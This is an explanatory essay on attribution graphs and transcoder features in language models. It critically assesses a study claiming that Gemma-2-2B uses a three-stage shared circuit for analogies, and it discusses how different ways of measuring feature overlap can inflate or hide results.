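# What the layers of shared features show about how a language model reasons within a category

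## Features, attribution graphs and what a circuit claim says

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network produces its outputs, step by step, in terms of internal parts that people can inspect. For language models, researchers often take a prompt, trace which internal units contributed to the model's next word, and draw the result as a graph. Some repeat this over many prompts that call for the same kind of reasoning (a category, such as analogies, factual recall or medical questions), keep the units that recur, and note which layers they are in.

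Researchers often interpret the layers of shared features as stages of a single circuit that serves the whole category, in which early layers handle syntax, middle layers hold knowledge of the subject, and late layers select the answer. A study of analogies argues along these lines. This is a claim about mechanism, but the evidence for it is mostly counts of units per layer. How much the counts can support depends on what the units are and how they were selected for the graph.

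### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A modern language model is usually a transformer. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. Each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones. Its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, with a large collection of neurons. In slightly simplified form, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as

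$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's heads.

Each part of a layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers added. A layer near the end can therefore use something that layer 2 added, even if no layer in between used it. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

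An attention head does two separable jobs. It sets how much weight each earlier position gets (the attention pattern), and it transforms the information there and copies it to the current position. Attribution graphs treat these two jobs very differently.

### From neurons to features

Individual neurons are poor units of study because most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The paper's smallest example stores two features in a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. If the two rarely occur together, a decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is nearly always right. It fails when both are present and cancel. Neurons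 can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular.

Researchers get around this with sparse dictionaries, auxiliary networks that they train on the model's activations. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, set it out, a dictionary takes activations $h$, computes

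$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and uses $W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$ to reconstruct some target. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. There are far more entries than there are dimensions in $h$, often 32 times as many, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given input. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which is what it contributes when it does. What separates the main kinds of dictionary is the target:

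- A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it took in. It describes what is represented at one place in the model.
- A per-layer transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts that block's output, so it can stand in for the block.
- A cross-layer transcoder does this for all layers jointly. Each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

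The choice between the two transcoders matters when counting features by layer, because it can change the counts even for the same model and prompt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that when information persists through the model, a per-layer transcoder tends to rediscover it at each layer as a separate feature, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compare the two on the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features at layer 1.

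The collapsed, cross-layer graph is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups reinforce each other layer after layer. The cross-layer graph cannot show this reinforcement, so it is inaccurate if the model does work that way. Cross-layer transcoders are also harder to train, which matters for open models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public website for building these graphs, offers per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

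### Building an attribution graph

The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence.

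To find out, they used the method of Ameisen and colleagues, which begins by replacing the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder only roughly approximates the blocks it replaces. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder (10 million features) matched the original's top next token on half of the test prompts, in a test set that excluded easy tokens. For Haiku, they trained 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and the normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

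Because such errors compound from layer to layer, the researchers correct them separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected network matches the original exactly on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two networks work the same way inside.

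Freezing buys linearity. With the other nonlinear parts held fixed, the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. In the simplest case, two per-layer features at the same position with no attention involved, Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. It depends on the trained networks alone and stays the same for every prompt. The general version also sums over paths through the frozen attention heads and over all the layers to which a cross-layer feature contributes. One can then break down the input to a "Texas" feature exactly: so much from Dallas features, so much from other features and token vectors,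 so much from error.

An error node represents the part of an MLP output that the transcoder does not reconstruct. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a backward trace stops when it reaches one.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, and most of them hardly matter. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Suppose Dallas features supply half the input to a Texas feature, and that feature supplies a fifth of the input to the "Austin" logit: this path then adds 0.1 to the influence of Dallas on the answer. Summing over paths of every length gives

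$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

with $A$ now the rescaled matrix. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for 80% of the total, then keep edges up to 98% in the same way.

They describe these thresholds as arbitrary, and the choice greatly affects how many nodes remain. On one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, 0.9 left 137, the default of 0.8 left 55, and 0.7 left 27. Hanna and colleagues' open-source library runs the procedure on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and their code example uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges. Whether a feature appears in most graphs of a category therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the thresholds.

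The remaining graph still takes work to read, so people usually group related features by hand into supernodes. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, "capital" features feed "say a capital" features, and both routes lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs the two steps and that a shortcut also contributes. This example is one of their successes. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

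### What the graph leaves out

The largest gap in attribution graphs is attention. A graph with frozen attention patterns shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the heads attended to that position, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year World War II ended, with three lettered options, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the prompt. It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. Any category built from multiple-choice questions has this problem.

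*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial fix. Before its final normalisation, an attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the attending position and one from the position it attends to. The researchers split each vector into features and listed which pairs of features raise the score. On the World War II question, they found "correct answer" features on the right option, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. However, the method required them to switch to sparse autoencoders, so effects through the MLP blocks were no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt studied.

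Error nodes are the other obvious gap in attribution graphs. In the graph for an obfuscated request to write malware, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and nobody could trace the source of the model's refusal. A less obvious gap is that the graphs show only active features. If the model answers because one feature has suppressed another, the graph omits the suppressed feature, even though its inactivity is part of the explanation.

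### From one prompt to a category

Attention patterns and errors differ from prompt to prompt, so an attribution graph describes only one prompt. The Dallas example shows why it is awkward to generalize from one graph to "how the model does capital-city questions". Lindsey and colleagues traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. The new graph had the same shape, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". The part about capitals carried over. Keeping only the features common to many such graphs would therefore probably identify the type of question but leave out the interesting intermediate step, the state, because it is different every time.

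Ameisen and colleagues suggest the opposite filter, which excludes the features present in every prompt of a family. Many features in a graph are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. The filter is meant to remove these and isolate the interesting part. Shared features may still be useful, but this is a reason to be cautious about treating them as the core of the reasoning.

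Low overlap is hard to interpret too. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Dictionaries tend to split a general concept into many narrow features, and larger dictionaries seem to split it into even narrower ones, so two prompts can share a mechanism while sharing few features.

They got further with addition. They ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, kept the features active on at least ten of them, and computed the connections from the weights alone. Most of the connections made sense. For example, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" fed features for "the sum ends in 5". But addition is unusually well suited to this approach, since one can plot each feature's activity on every possible input. Across ordinary text, many of the strongest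 weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together.

### Circuits, ablation and steering

Researchers use the word "circuit" loosely. It originally meant a subgraph of a network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. Many now use it for any subgraph of components whose edge strengths come from some attribution or intervention. Dunefsky and colleagues look for a subgraph responsible for most of a model's behaviour on a given task, which already spans many prompts, while Ameisen and colleagues use each graph to explain a single prompt. A category circuit here means a set of units and connections that supposedly carries out a category's reasoning on all its prompts. Saying that a model has one is a much bigger claim than explaining one prompt with a graph.

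Researchers test a circuit by intervening on the original model and measuring what changes. Ablation replaces a unit's contribution with zero or an average value. Steering adds or subtracts a feature's direction at a chosen strength. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues set groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas", left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it name things that are not capitals. They then replaced the middle step by suppressing "Texas" and activating the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step account, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento.

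Ameisen and colleagues concede that, with attention frozen, suppressing a feature is almost bound to lower the features it feeds directly. The informative effects are therefore those further along and in the output. The researchers also often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The stand-in network matched the real one reasonably well one layer after a disturbance, but much less well over many layers. The graphs are least reliable for long-range circuits, such as one that supposedly runs from early syntax to late answer selection.

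### Active, influential, or playing a role

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish three claims about a feature. The weakest is that the feature is active on a prompt. Hundreds of features are active on every token, and pruning removes most of them. A stronger claim is that the feature influences the output. Its place in a pruned graph is an estimate of that influence based on the stand-in network, and researchers can measure the influence by ablating the feature in the real model. The strongest claim is that the feature has a certain role, meaning that it contributes something specific to the computation.

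In the Dallas graph, the texts that activate a feature don't always show what it does on the prompt. One Texas feature activates on text about law and government in Texas. It contributes to the answer here because it represents Texas, not because of its legal content, though that content might matter on another prompt. Another feature, in a late layer, activates just before the word "Austin" but lowers the probability of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. Someone who labelled this feature from the texts alone, as automated labelling often does, could easily call it a "say Austin" feature. Pruning would not reveal the mistake, because it uses absolute values and so ranks a feature that opposes the answer just as highly as one that supports it.

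Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A claim about roles, such as "middle layers hold domain knowledge", has to reach the top two levels. At the fifth level, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the sixth, the account predicts the results of interventions that were not used to construct it. A count of recurring features per layer, taken from pruned graphs, is evidence of estimated influence. Showing what those layers do also requires interventions.

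## The argument from layers to mechanism, in a study of analogies

The step from shared features to a staged circuit is an argument with four premises:

1. Features that recur across a category's prompts belong to the mechanism the model uses for that category.
2. The labels of these features show what they do. (A label is a short phrase, which another language model usually writes after reading texts on which the feature is active.)
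3. The labels sort by depth, with syntax in the early layers, knowledge of the subject in the middle and answer selection in the late layers.
4. This order is the causal order of processing, so each group of features works on what the previous group produced.

If all four hold, the model uses one staged circuit for the whole category. But each can fail even when the others hold. Features may recur only because the prompts have the same wording. A label may describe the texts that activate a feature but not the feature's role. The sorting may reflect the expectations of whoever did it. And features at layers 5 and 9 can work in parallel, since both add to the residual stream and a late layer can read either one directly.

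### Five prompts and 180 shared features

The argument is easiest to examine in a study of analogies from March 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B*. Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a circuit that the model uses for analogies in general. Their study is an unreviewed project page, and they ran much of the work through Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. They also published their prompts, steering results and instructions to the agent, so readers can check the claims against the data.

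The study is part of a larger project led by Konstantinos Krampis. The project's plan, *AutoCircuit*, is to have AI agents search large numbers of attribution graphs for recurring patterns, which it assumes from the start are reusable circuits. *AutoCircuit* names false positives as the main risk and proposes that people check a sample of the agents' choices by hand, but Alagbe and colleagues report no such check.

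They used five prompts:

- "Paris is to France as Berlin is to"
- "Paris is to France as Rome is to"
- "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to"
- "Doctor is to hospital as teacher is to"
- "Fish is to water as bird is to"

For each one, Neuronpedia produced an attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, using transcoders with 16,384 features per layer. The graphs had between 905 and 1,071 nodes after pruning. With $G_i$ as the set of features in graph $i$, the consensus set at threshold $k$ is

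$$C_k = \Big\{ f : \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}[f \in G_i] \ge k \Big\}$$

This gave 510 features in at least three graphs, 277 in at least four and 180 in all five. Alagbe and colleagues call the 180 the core circuit. After looking up labels for the top recurring features, they divided the circuit into three phases:

- **Phase 1 (layers 0–4)** parses the template. Its labels include "the word 'to'" at layer 0 and "'to' followed by a verb" at layer 1.
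- **Phase 2 (layers 5–9)** recognises the analogy. It includes a layer-5 feature with the label "analogies" and a layer-8 feature with the label "analogies or comparisons".
- **Phase 3 (layers 10–13)** combines the relation with knowledge of the subject. Its main feature, at layer 13, has the label "comparisons between disciplines and relationships between concepts".

They then steered features at a strength of −20 and recorded the first token the model produced. The main results were:

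| Prompt ends in | Normal answer (probability) | Layer-0 "to" feature suppressed | Four Phase 2 features suppressed | Five Phase 1 features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is to | Germany (0.973) | Berlin | France | (empty) |
| Rome is to | Italy (0.974) | Rome | France | (empty) |
| Tokyo is to | Japan (0.990) | Tokyo | France | (empty) |
| teacher is to | school (0.486) | school | be | to |
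| bird is to | air (0.117) | water | fish | to |

Suppressing the "analogies" feature alone changed none of the five answers, but suppressing it together with the three other Phase 2 features turned all three capital answers into "France". Alagbe and colleagues call this their most informative experiment. They interpret this to mean that the model still associated Paris with France but could no longer transfer the relation to a new city, and so that the four features carry out the transfer together.

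### Recurrence without a baseline

All five prompts have the form "A is to B as C is to", and three of them also share the pair Paris and France. Features that respond to this wording will recur even if they have nothing to do with analogies. The node counts suggest that some of the recurring features respond to the wording. Four of the five Phase 1 features appear exactly ten times across the five graphs, an average of twice per prompt, and the word "to" occurs twice in every prompt.

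The study has no prompts with the same wording but no analogy, and no estimate of how often features recur by chance. It would need both to tell analogy features from wording features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* used a simple chance baseline and found that the features that best predicted a concept appeared in its graphs 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature.

The most frequent feature in the study's tables is a layer-4 feature labeled "code snippets and license agreements", which doesn't look related to analogies. It has 22 nodes across the five graphs, twice as many as the "analogies" feature. The layer-8 feature for "analogies or comparisons" is next with 21, and two more features with labels about code, at layers 3 and 6, have 20 each. If recurrence were enough to make a feature part of the mechanism, all three code features would be part of it too.

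Alagbe and colleagues set the code-and-legal features aside as inert because suppressing them one at a time rarely changed an answer. But suppressing the "analogies" feature alone never changed an answer, while suppressing the layer-6 code-and-legal feature alone changed the bird answer from "air" to "sky". They kept the "analogies" feature because of what happened when they suppressed four features together, a test they never ran on the code-and-legal features. The clearest difference between the features they kept and those they set aside is their labels.

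It's also unclear whether the prompts require an analogy. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied similar prompts in three larger open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and excluded every item that a model could answer without the first pair. For example, a model that continues "1984 is to" with "George Orwell" may only be associating the book with its author. Alagbe and colleagues didn't test whether Gemma-2-2B continues "Berlin is to" with "Germany" without the first pair, but it might well do so for the same reason. If it does, the features that recognise an analogy could be active on the prompt and still have little to do with the answer, which would fit the finding that the "analogies" feature didn't change anything.

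A high influence score in the study may also indicate low influence. The highest score in all five graphs is about 0.800, the same as the node threshold, which Hanna and colleagues describe as a limit on cumulative influence. A node's score is therefore probably the share of total influence held by that node and all the more influential ones, so a node with a high score barely made it into the graph. Alagbe and colleagues treat high scores as a sign of importance and instructed the agent to choose features for steering by highest average score, but if the scores are cumulative, the agent would have been choosing the weakest features.

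### Where the other 130 features are

A claim about stages needs to cover the depth of the model, and the study's table of shared features by layer covers only part of it:

| Layers | Features in all five graphs | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1–4 | 19 | 4.8 |
| 5–6 | 12 | 6 |
| 8–13 | 7 | 1.2 |

The table accounts for only 50 of the 180 features and has no row for layer 7 or for layers 14 to 25. If the other 130 features are in those 13 layers, they average ten per layer, and most of the consensus set is in the second half of the model. If the table instead lists only some of the features in layers 0 to 13, it doesn't show how the full set is distributed across layers. Either way, it doesn't support the paper's claim that the early layers hold the largest share.

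The missing rows matter most for the last stage. In the usual version of the argument, late layers select the answer. The study's Phase 3 ends at layer 13, about halfway through the model. Alagbe and colleagues assign layers 14 to 25 to retrieving domain knowledge and formatting the output, but they list none of the 180 shared features in those layers. Their assignment also puts knowledge retrieval after the analogy stage, while the usual version puts it in the middle. This order fits poorly with their account of the layer-13 feature, which is supposed to combine the relation with domain knowledge that later layers retrieve.

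They used a different procedure to choose which late-layer features to steer. For each prompt, they followed the five strongest paths back from the answer and five more forward from the input. They call the features on these paths the prompt's backbone. Each of the five backbones has nine or ten features, nearly all from layer 16 onwards. Suppressing a whole backbone disrupted the answer on all five prompts, and the main claim that the circuit is "collectively necessary" comes from this test.

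However, no feature is in all five backbones. The most widely shared one, from layer 25, is in four. The Berlin and Tokyo backbones share one feature, though their prompts differ by a single word. None of the nine labelled features from the three phases is in any backbone. Alagbe and colleagues even used two of the Phase 2 features as off-backbone controls, hoping that suppressing them would have no effect. The study therefore uses "circuit" for both a list of shared features and a set of mostly prompt-specific paths, and evidence that the model needs the paths doesn't show that it needs the shared features.

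The backbone tests give a reason for caution when inferring mechanisms from graphs. On the Berlin prompt, the feature with the strongest edge, at layer 21, was not necessary on its own, and only one of the nine features was.

### Cross-layer or per-layer

Alagbe and colleagues wrongly describe their transcoders as "a 26-layer cross-layer transcoder". The transcoders come from Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, a release with a separate folder for each layer. Hanna and colleagues' tracer on Neuronpedia lists the same set in its menu as "Per Layer Transcoders", and the documentation for their library keeps it separate from two cross-layer sets for the same model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which uses the transcoders on the same model, calls their units "single-layer transcoder features".

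The mistake affects how to read the phases, because per-layer transcoders tend to learn persistent information again at every layer. The study reports comparison features at layers 5, 8, 9 and 13. These could be four steps in a computation, or one piece of information that four transcoders each learned separately.

It also weakens the second piece of evidence for the phases, that activations grow with depth, from 1.5–6.4 at layer 0 to 9.1–16.3 at layers 10 to 13. Alagbe and colleagues interpret this growth as a signal that accumulates as the model assembles the relation. But each layer has its own dictionary, so an activation of 6 at layer 0 and one of 12 at layer 10 aren't obviously on the same scale.

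### How the phases got their boundaries

The definition of Phase 2 makes it hard to accept Alagbe and colleagues' claim that the boundaries between phases emerged from the labels rather than being imposed in advance. A feature belongs to Phase 2 if it is in layers 5 to 9 and its label refers to analogies, comparisons or relations, so the features of Phase 2 are bound to have relational labels and to sit in those layers. The layer-6 feature for code and legal jargon is in the right range but is excluded because of its label. The layer-13 feature has a label about comparisons but is too deep, so it goes to Phase 3. A layer-5 feature with the label "the phrase 'it is to'" goes to Phase 1, even though Phase 1 supposedly ends at layer 4.

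The phases rest on very few labels, since the study's phase tables contain only eleven features, compared with 180 in the consensus set. One of the eleven, at layer 11, is labeled "references to historical or social change", which has no obvious connection to integrating a relation. Even accurate labels might not describe what a feature does, as the "say Austin" case in Lindsey and colleagues' work showed.

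The instructions to the coding agent are more revealing. In Alagbe and colleagues' supplement, the prompt for a structured session describes recurring features as "the shared computational building blocks" of the category's circuit, so the agent receives the first premise as a fact. The agent then has to say whether the labels form groups, and the prompt gives the example of structural and syntactic features in early layers, domain knowledge in middle layers, and answer selection in late layers. Next, the agent has to say what this pattern suggests about how the model carries out the category's reasoning "as a shared circuit".

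The instructions for factual recall and linguistic prompts are the same except for one word at the top, so an agent working on any of the three categories gets the three-stage pattern as a suggestion before it sees any labels. For each prompt, a function also divides 40 labelled nodes into early, middle and late bands, and the agent has to explain what each band means computationally. An agent that follows these instructions will describe three stages whether or not the model works in stages.

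This doesn't prove that the published phases came from the example. An earlier session produced the raw results behind the paper, and its prompt didn't mention the pattern. The final phases also differ from the example, since the middle one is about analogies, not domain knowledge. Still, the agent's task in that earlier prompt was to find "the analogical circuit", which presupposes that one exists. At a minimum, the claim that nobody imposed boundaries needs independent support, such as a blind test in which people or models sort the labels without knowing the layers.

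### What "France" shows

The collective suppression of Phase 2 is still the study's best evidence, because it intervenes on the real model and has a striking result. Its main problem is that Alagbe and colleagues didn't run a matched control, suppressing four random features from the same layers at the same strength. Their control tests suppressed one feature at a time, so they can't tell whether any four features would have done similar damage. The shared features' typical activations were between 7 and 14 at layers 5 to 9, so if the steering scale is comparable, a strength of −20 does more than switch a feature off and pushes the model into a state it may never reach on ordinary text. Suppressing a full backbone produced outputs such as "of of of of of" and "1111", which look more like general damage than the loss of one operation.

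A simpler mechanism could also produce "France". Many transformers have induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The prompt ends in "to", and the previous "to" comes just before "France". A model that can no longer work out the analogy, for any reason, could fall back on copying, which doesn't require the fact that Paris is in France. One could test this by suppressing the same four features on a false pair, such as "Paris is to Peru as Berlin is to". If the model answers "Peru", it is copying.

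The other two prompts fit neither explanation well. If the model had kept the first pair and lost only the transfer, it should have answered "hospital" and "water", and simple copying predicts the same words. The model answered "be" and "fish". The finding that the model falls back on the answer from the first pair therefore comes from three prompts with the same first pair, which is close to a single observation.

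Some of the smaller results are weaker than they look. The model gives "air" a probability of only 0.117, so almost any disturbance can change the answer to the bird prompt. Three of the single-feature suppressions in the phase tests changed it to "sky". Alagbe and colleagues count this as a disruption, although their list of prompts gives "air / sky" as the expected answer.

They also ran eleven tests of what they call sufficiency, in which they boosted a backbone feature on an altered prompt. They reported five successes, but the tests give no evidence of sufficiency. In all five, the answer the feature "induced" was already the correct one for the altered prompt, such as "Germany" for "Madrid is to Spain as Berlin is to". They didn't report what the model would have answered without the boost. When they boosted a feature on a prompt that called for a different answer from the original,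 such as a Rome feature on a prompt about Tokyo, the original answer didn't appear.

### Causal order, and support from other studies

For the fourth premise, Alagbe and colleagues infer a hierarchy in which Phase 1 feeds Phase 2, and Phase 2 feeds Phase 3 and the late layers. In a transformer, later layers can't affect earlier ones at the same or earlier positions, so any influence between phases could only run in this direction. The study recorded only output tokens, so it leaves open whether that influence exists. One could test for it by suppressing the Phase 1 features and measuring whether the Phase 2 features become less active, then restoring the Phase 2 features to see whether the answer comes back.

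They also conclude that each phase is collectively necessary, but they never tested Phase 3 as a group. Suppressing its layer-13 feature alone changed nothing. They also suppressed that feature together with the nine features of the other two phases, but the answers were already broken before they added it to the suppressed set.

Their other support comes from earlier work, mainly *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which also describes three stages. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B, a much larger open model, sequences of random tokens that follow a rule such as ABA or ABB. The prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, which the model completed correctly 95% of the time. In their account, early attention heads turn tokens into abstract variables (A or B), intermediate heads predict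 which variable comes next, and later heads retrieve the token that the variable stands for.

They tested these roles directly by writing pairs of prompts in which the same token plays a different role, copying a head's output from one prompt into the other, and measuring how far the model's answer shifted towards the one that fits the new role. Other pairs kept the rule and swapped the tokens, to isolate heads that carry the token itself. Early and intermediate heads stood out in the first test, and later heads in the second. This is much stronger evidence for stages than labels are. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on such a task also develop the early type of head.

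Little of this carries over to the 180 features. The rule task uses arbitrary tokens, so the model needs no knowledge of the world, and the answer is always in the prompt, whereas "Germany" doesn't appear in the analogy prompt. The stages also differ. Yang and colleagues' early heads already represent abstract roles, while the early features in the analogy study mostly track the word "to". Finally, the mechanism consists of attention heads, and attribution graphs don't explain where heads attend, a limit that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also notes. The graphs would therefore miss much of a similar mechanism in Gemma-2-2B.

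Lee and colleagues' results are a closer match in subject but not in layer depth. When they blocked the final token from attending to the second or third item of an analogy, performance fell mainly around the middle to upper layers. These positions also carried information about the relation well into those layers in the cases the models got right. The supposed analogy hub in Gemma-2-2B is rather early by comparison, at layers 5 to 9 of 26, although depths in different models are only roughly comparable.

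Lee and colleagues also found that extracting the relation and applying it are separate problems. Giving a model a first pair from an analogy it had solved fixed up to 38.4% of its errors. Of the errors that remained, copying the internal state at the second item into the position of the word "as" fixed up to 38.1%. We therefore can't tell from the output tokens alone whether a wrong answer such as "France" means that the model never extracted the relation or that it extracted the relation but failed to pass it on.

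## Counting shared features layer by layer

Researchers build a depth profile by counting the features that recur in a category's graphs and sorting them by layer, as Alagbe and colleagues did with their 180. The profile's peak can move when researchers measure overlap differently, choose another baseline, divide by the number of active features or, above all, trace different prompts, so the profile reflects their choices as well as the model.

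### Measuring overlap

Suppose a category has $n$ prompts, and $G_i^\ell$ is the set of features at layer $\ell$ in the graph for prompt $i$. The consensus set for that layer, $C_k^\ell$, contains the features that are in at least $k$ of these sets. The simplest depth profile is the size of $C_k^\ell$ at each layer. That size depends partly on the number of prompts. If a feature has to be in every graph, an extra prompt can remove features from the consensus set but never add any, so five prompts tend to give a larger set than fifty. Stating $k$ as a share of the prompts, such as 80%, makes studies easier to compare.

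The Jaccard index compares two graphs at a time. It divides the number of features they have in common by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index $J$ runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets), and its values tend to look low. Two graphs with 200 features each and 100 in common score 100/300, or 0.33, even though each shares half its features with the other. For graphs of equal size, the fraction of features each shares with the other is $2J/(1+J)$. Unequal sizes limit how high the index can go. If one graph has 50 features and another has 500, $J$ can't exceed 0.1, even if the larger graph contains all of the smaller one.

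One way to avoid the size problem is to fix the number of units in advance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to compare 46 tasks across six models. It considers only neurons that support the correct answer, whereas a pruned attribution graph also keeps units that oppose it. For each task, it keeps the top 0.1% by attribution, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. It then computes the Jaccard index for every pair of tasks.

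A high average Jaccard index doesn't show that a category has a common core of features that appear in every prompt's graph. For example, three prompts could each have a graph with 100 features. In one case, 50 features are in all three graphs, and each graph's other 50 are unique to it. In the other case, each graph shares 50 features with one of the other graphs and a different 50 with the other, and no feature is in all three. Every pair has a Jaccard index of 0.33 in both cases, but only the first case has a common core. To show that one circuit serves a whole category, researchers need to find the first pattern, which requires counting features across all the prompts rather than comparing pairs.

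The reuse fraction does this and also adjusts for the size of the graphs:

$$R_k^\ell = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|G_i^\ell \cap C_k^\ell|}{|G_i^\ell|}$$

It is the average share of a prompt's features at a layer that belong to the consensus set. With $k = 3$, it is 0.5 in the first case above and 0 in the second.

### What inflates overlap

Shared wording is the most obvious cause of inflated overlap. In a model like Gemma-2-2B, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so two prompts that begin "The capital of the state containing" have identical activations on those six words in every layer. The same features will appear there regardless of how the model processes the city that follows. In the analogy study, three of the five prompts begin with the same five words.

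Prompts with different words can still have the same format. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* describes a layer-11 feature that is in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none for simple recall. The feature seems to detect questions that offer two options, rather than reasoning, because the texts that activate it contain comparisons such as "formal or casual". The reasoning and recall questions came from different datasets, and their format changed along with the category.

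Other features recur because they are active on a wide range of text. In the same study, one layer-0 feature appears in the graphs of 87 of 100 film reviews and is about equally active on positive and negative ones. It seems to respond to the way people write film reviews, not to sentiment. It also appears in about half of the graphs for toxic text, so a count of shared features would put it in the core of both categories.

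Counting nodes instead of features adds another distortion. A node is a feature at one token position, so a single feature can add several nodes to a graph, as the features for "to" did in the analogy study. Researchers can fix this by merging nodes with the same layer and index. If they match nodes by position, they can miss real overlap, because one extra word early in a prompt shifts the position of every token after it.

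Comparisons within a single graph are even worse, because everything in it comes from the same run of the model. An unreviewed post that the forum LessWrong rejected reports a similarity of 0.921 between the features behind two cities in the same country when both came from one Gemma-2-2B graph. It reports only 0.019 for the same city across graphs of different prompts, no higher than for cities in different countries.

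### What hides overlap

Pruning can remove a feature from a graph even though the feature is active and useful on the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs. Twenty of the 27 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were in all three pruned graphs. The proportion of shared features is therefore 74% if counted by activity and 37% if counted by estimated influence.

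The loss grows with the number of prompts. Suppose a feature helps on every prompt in a category and has an 80% chance of surviving the pruning each time. It will appear in all five graphs only a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), but in at least three of them 94% of the time. A consensus set that requires features to appear in every graph is therefore likely to omit much of whatever common mechanism exists. Lowering the threshold recovers the omitted features but also lets in more that are unrelated to the category.

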